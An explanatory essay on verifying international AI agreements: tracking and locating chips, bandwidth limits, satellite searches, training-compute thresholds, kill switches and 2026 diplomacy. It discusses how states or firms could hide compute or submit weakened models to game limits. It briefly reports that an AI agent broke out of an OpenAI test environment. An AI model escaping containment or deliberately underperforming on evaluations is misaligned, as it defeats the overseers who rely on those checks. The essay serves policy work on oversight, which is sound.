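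Nuclear inspection works much better for declared material than for secret programmes. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha but missed the weapons research Iraq was doing there and elsewhere. The agency responded in 1997 with an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places in countries that accept it.

The IAEA can't close a reactor or punish anyone. Its board of 35 states can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the veto that Baruch objected to still applies. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The five countries with a veto are also the treaty's recognised nuclear powers, and they let the agency inspect only the civilian sites they choose.

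Proposals for AI would copy the IAEA's use of declarations, cameras and visits, and most would add powers the agency lacks. In its 2023 post, OpenAI called for an authority that could require audits and restrict how developers deploy their systems. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let a technical body limit how chips operate, including how fast they exchange data. The draft defends continuous monitoring by noting that American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector on site.

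### Counting the chips

Inspectors could look for data centres or track chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of verification methods, favours tracking chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, while a cheating government could try to avoid detection by linking several small data centres to train one model.

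Owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would visit, check a random sample and leave cameras behind. This needs no new technology. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing, a sample of n chips will include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When 1% are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Sampling can't reveal chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming specific companies, and the other 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when the owner is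 known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the total, although it looked just for large sites.

New chips are much easier to count. Inspectors could record each one at the factory and follow it through packaging to a data centre. If they lost track, the members could halt production by closing only a few factories. A government can't yet build a secret factory for frontier chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret production to become feasible if dangerous models eventually need only simpler chips.

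### Locating them

A camera can show that a chip is still in its rack, but only if inspectors are allowed to install the camera. A chip could also report its location by replying to trusted servers that time its responses. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and the chip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

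The check depends on a secret key inside the chip, which proves which chip is answering. If an owner extracted the key, another device in Singapore could answer while the real chip worked elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would withstand an attack by a determined state. They expected chips with better protection to take at least two years. A faster option would add a small secure processor to existing chips and seal both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

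*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) still classed timing checks as novel and remote video inspections as relatively established. Nvidia has developed location software, but customers choose whether to install it. The software may help a company find stolen chips, but a treaty would need a check that a dishonest government couldn't switch off.

### Checking what they are doing

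Confirming a chip's location does not show whether it is training a banned model. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that each data centre keep records of its work and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a secret training run. Inspectors could rerun part of the recorded work and compare the results, but they would need a computing site that both governments trusted not to leak the developer's code, which would be very hard to build.

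Inspectors could learn something from a site's power use without seeing any code, but developers might be able to disguise training as permitted work. Scher and Thiergart think slowing the connections between groups of chips is more promising. Chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights during training, but send out little more than text when running a finished model.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each correction to a weight takes 2 bytes, and a group of 128 chips can send out 1 megabyte per second. That is enough for about 250,000 tokens of text per second, but a full set of corrections would take 23 days to send. Operators could impose this limit with small changes to existing equipment. But a training method that exchanged a hundredth as much data could send each set in less than six hours, and researchers are working on such methods.

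Slow connections would do little to limit the power that comes from running a model. A million chips split into such groups could still run 6.25 million copies, assuming, as before, 50 copies per eight chips. An agreement that restricts only training would let the owners of the most compute keep the largest AI workforces.

Inspectors could also test the models. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. This mode could help show that the model being tested is the one the company uses. Scher and Thiergart question whether the protection is strong enough against a major state, and warn that testing methods are too immature to confirm many important properties of a model.

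### Finding hidden sites

If some chips never entered the register, inspectors would have to look for the buildings that hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how a data centre's appearance changes with its size.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
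| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, and inspectors could visit them all, but they could not visit the 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Steady power use also does not prove that a site is a data centre, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines use power at a steady rate too.

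These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. Their estimates rely on public research, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Whistleblowers may be more useful than satellites, because a large site needs builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk, though a small site needs far fewer people.

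### What 1% of the chips could train

Suppose the world has ten million AI chips and inspectors miss 1% of them. Each of the 100,000 hidden chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100, and a training run uses 40% of that speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. The hidden chips would perform 35 times as many operations as the European threshold and 3.5 times as many as the Californian one. Both laws impose duties such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, but neither bans large training runs. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs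 above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations depending on the proposal.

| Threshold (operations) | Source | Chips needed for 100 days | Share of ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the 2025 draft treaty | 290 | 0.003% |
| 10²⁵ | EU law | 2,900 | 0.03% |
| 10²⁶ | California law | 29,000 | 0.3% |
| 10²⁷ | Ban in two other proposals | 290,000 | 3% |

To enforce a ban on training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 99.7% of the chips. A cheat could also use fewer chips and wait longer. With 10,000 chips, the run would take 290 days.

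More efficient training weakens any fixed threshold. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency assumed earlier, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. About 1,100 chips could train it in 100 days, at a site that satellites would probably miss. Regulators would have to either permit more dangerous models every year or lower the threshold and inspect many more sites, most of them harmless. The thresholds in the strictest and loosest proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000, or only about six years of progress at that rate.

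But the same hidden chips would matter less in a race for dominance. World computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If growth continued at that rate and inspectors tracked every new chip, a hidden 1% would fall to about 0.03% of the total after three years. Those chips might still be enough to train a model that helps terrorists make a weapon, but they would be a poor basis for outcompeting the United States or China. Inspection could therefore guard against a secret bid for dominance for longer than it could keep anyone from gaining a particular dangerous ability. This advantage would shrink if the agreement also slowed chip production.

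### Who would direct the inspectors

The IAEA's board appoints its director general with the approval of the full membership, and a country can refuse particular inspectors. An AI inspectorate could copy these rules, but it would have trouble finding independent staff, because most people who understand frontier training work, or hope to work, for the companies they would have to inspect.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run the system and what would happen after a violation. If inspectors could order a shutdown, they could act within hours, but a mistaken or corrupt order might cost a company billions. If the Security Council had to approve, any permanent member could use its veto to protect its own companies. As a compromise, inspectors could order a pause of a few days, which would lapse unless a large majority of member states extended it. The host country's police would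 still have to enforce the pause, so it would work much better against a company than against a government.

The members could punish a government by refusing to sell it chips. The IAEA has no comparable penalty, because uranium has many more suppliers. However, the few countries with chip suppliers would make the decision, and they might spare an ally.

Inspectors would also learn things that others could misuse. A register of every large data centre would give a state planning sabotage a list of targets. In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government, so China and the United States would each have good reason to suspect the other's inspectors. Scher and Thiergart favour gathering chips in fewer places, which would make them easier to count but also easier for a government, or a small group within one, to seize.

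### Switches inside chips

Some proposals would build the inspectorate's power into the hardware. A chip could require a fresh digital licence every few weeks and stop working without one. Whoever held the signing key could then shut down every such chip in the world by withholding new licences.

Export controls don't affect chips that a country has already bought. A remote switch would let the maker, or the maker's government, threaten to disable those chips too, so denial that now takes years could work overnight. Washington could instruct Nvidia as quickly as it instructed Anthropic in June.

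Location checks are less dangerous because they don't stop a chip from working. A foreign government would still learn where the chips were, and a later rule could require chips to shut down whenever they failed a check.

Nvidia opposes building such controls into its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a hidden control would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. Researchers soon found weaknesses in it. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off. These objections don't prove that every control is unsafe, but the security argument is strong against a remote switch, because one stolen key could disable chips in hospitals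 and banks as well as AI labs.

China fears the same features for a different reason. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no evidence of any. But it was reasonable to fear future controls, because members of Congress had introduced a bill in May to require location checks. If American chips came with such controls, Chinese companies would have one more reason to buy from Huawei, and the controls would then cover a smaller share of China's compute.

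Several governments could share the signing key, as Forethought proposes for model weights, but they would still have to trust the chips' designer. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments examine one another's chip designs and test finished chips, but a hidden flaw among billions of transistors would be very hard to find.

Cutting the power at an inspected site would be a safer last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it reliable once all the chips are in monitored buildings. It requires people on site, so a host government could block it. That makes it less effective against a cheating state, but also makes states much more likely to accept it.

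At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that her government should have its own way to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and she wanted this to be a condition of the sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This could protect Barbados from a misbehaving AI agent without giving anyone power over other countries, but the supplier could still cut Barbados off first.

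### Diplomacy up to December 2026

Governments discussed international oversight of AI much more seriously in the autumn of 2026, but no government had agreed to let foreign inspectors count its chips.

Twenty-one countries and the European Commission asked UN members in September to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Convening states is a much weaker power than ordering a shutdown. The Netherlands signed, which matters because ASML is Dutch, but Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not.

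France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reported that six countries and ten companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles to get access to markets. The European Union could make exclusion from its market a real penalty, since few developers would want to lose its customers.

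At the Barbados summit on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said AI was causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and people. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press member states to meet the deadline.

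On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is used for good and kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish draft standards for discussion. The G20 is a promising forum for the compact because it includes all six large countries missing from the September call.

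The British and UN outlines cover testing models and reporting incidents, and neither mentions counting chips. That makes them easier to accept, but a government or company could satisfy them by showing only the models it chose, and compute inspection is meant to find the rest.

OpenAI published its call for agreed limits on superintelligence on the same day as Burnham's proposal. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but does not say where to set it. Inspectors could easily calculate perplexity, its preferred measure, if they had the right model. But a limit would give companies a reason to make their models score badly. A company could submit an older model or train a new one to predict the test text slightly worse. Inspectors would need to confirm that they were testing the company's best model in its normal form,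 which brings back the problem of hidden compute.

### Why a leader would accept inspection

A cautious company might accept inspection so that its rivals have to be cautious too. In September, an agent broke out of one of OpenAI's test environments, and the company temporarily halted work on its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". Under common rules, its rivals would have had to pause as well. However, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Inspection might also help the leading company by reassuring governments that would otherwise take it over.

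States have accepted intrusive inspections when their rivals were inspected too. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country. The United States has less reason to agree to AI inspections while it is ahead, and President Trump has said as much. It might reconsider if its lead shrank, if it feared Chinese sabotage of its data centres, or if there were a frightening accident. China could gain more from inspections, because it would learn whether an American company was about to move far ahead.

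Both would need to believe that cheating was hard. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a banned training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a 100-day run would last over 27 years. They think verifying many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, if governments allow enough physical access. That condition is demanding because most of their methods needed years of development, and governments would have to rely on visits and cameras in the meantime.

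The two countries could also copy the nuclear treaty and inspect everyone except themselves. This inspectorate would be the easiest for them to accept and the worst for everyone else, because it would prevent new competitors while leaving the two strongest AI powers unrestricted. Other countries would probably want something in return, just as the nuclear treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. Participants at the Barbados summit asked for shared regional pools of chips.

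The type of limit would determine which country gained. If the United States and China both stopped training above the same threshold, their best models would become more alike, but the United States could still run about seven times as many copies. American leaders might accept that bargain because it would preserve their advantage, and Chinese leaders would refuse it for the same reason. A limit on total compute would be fairer to China, but the United States would have to switch off chips it had already paid for or stop adding new ones while China caught up.
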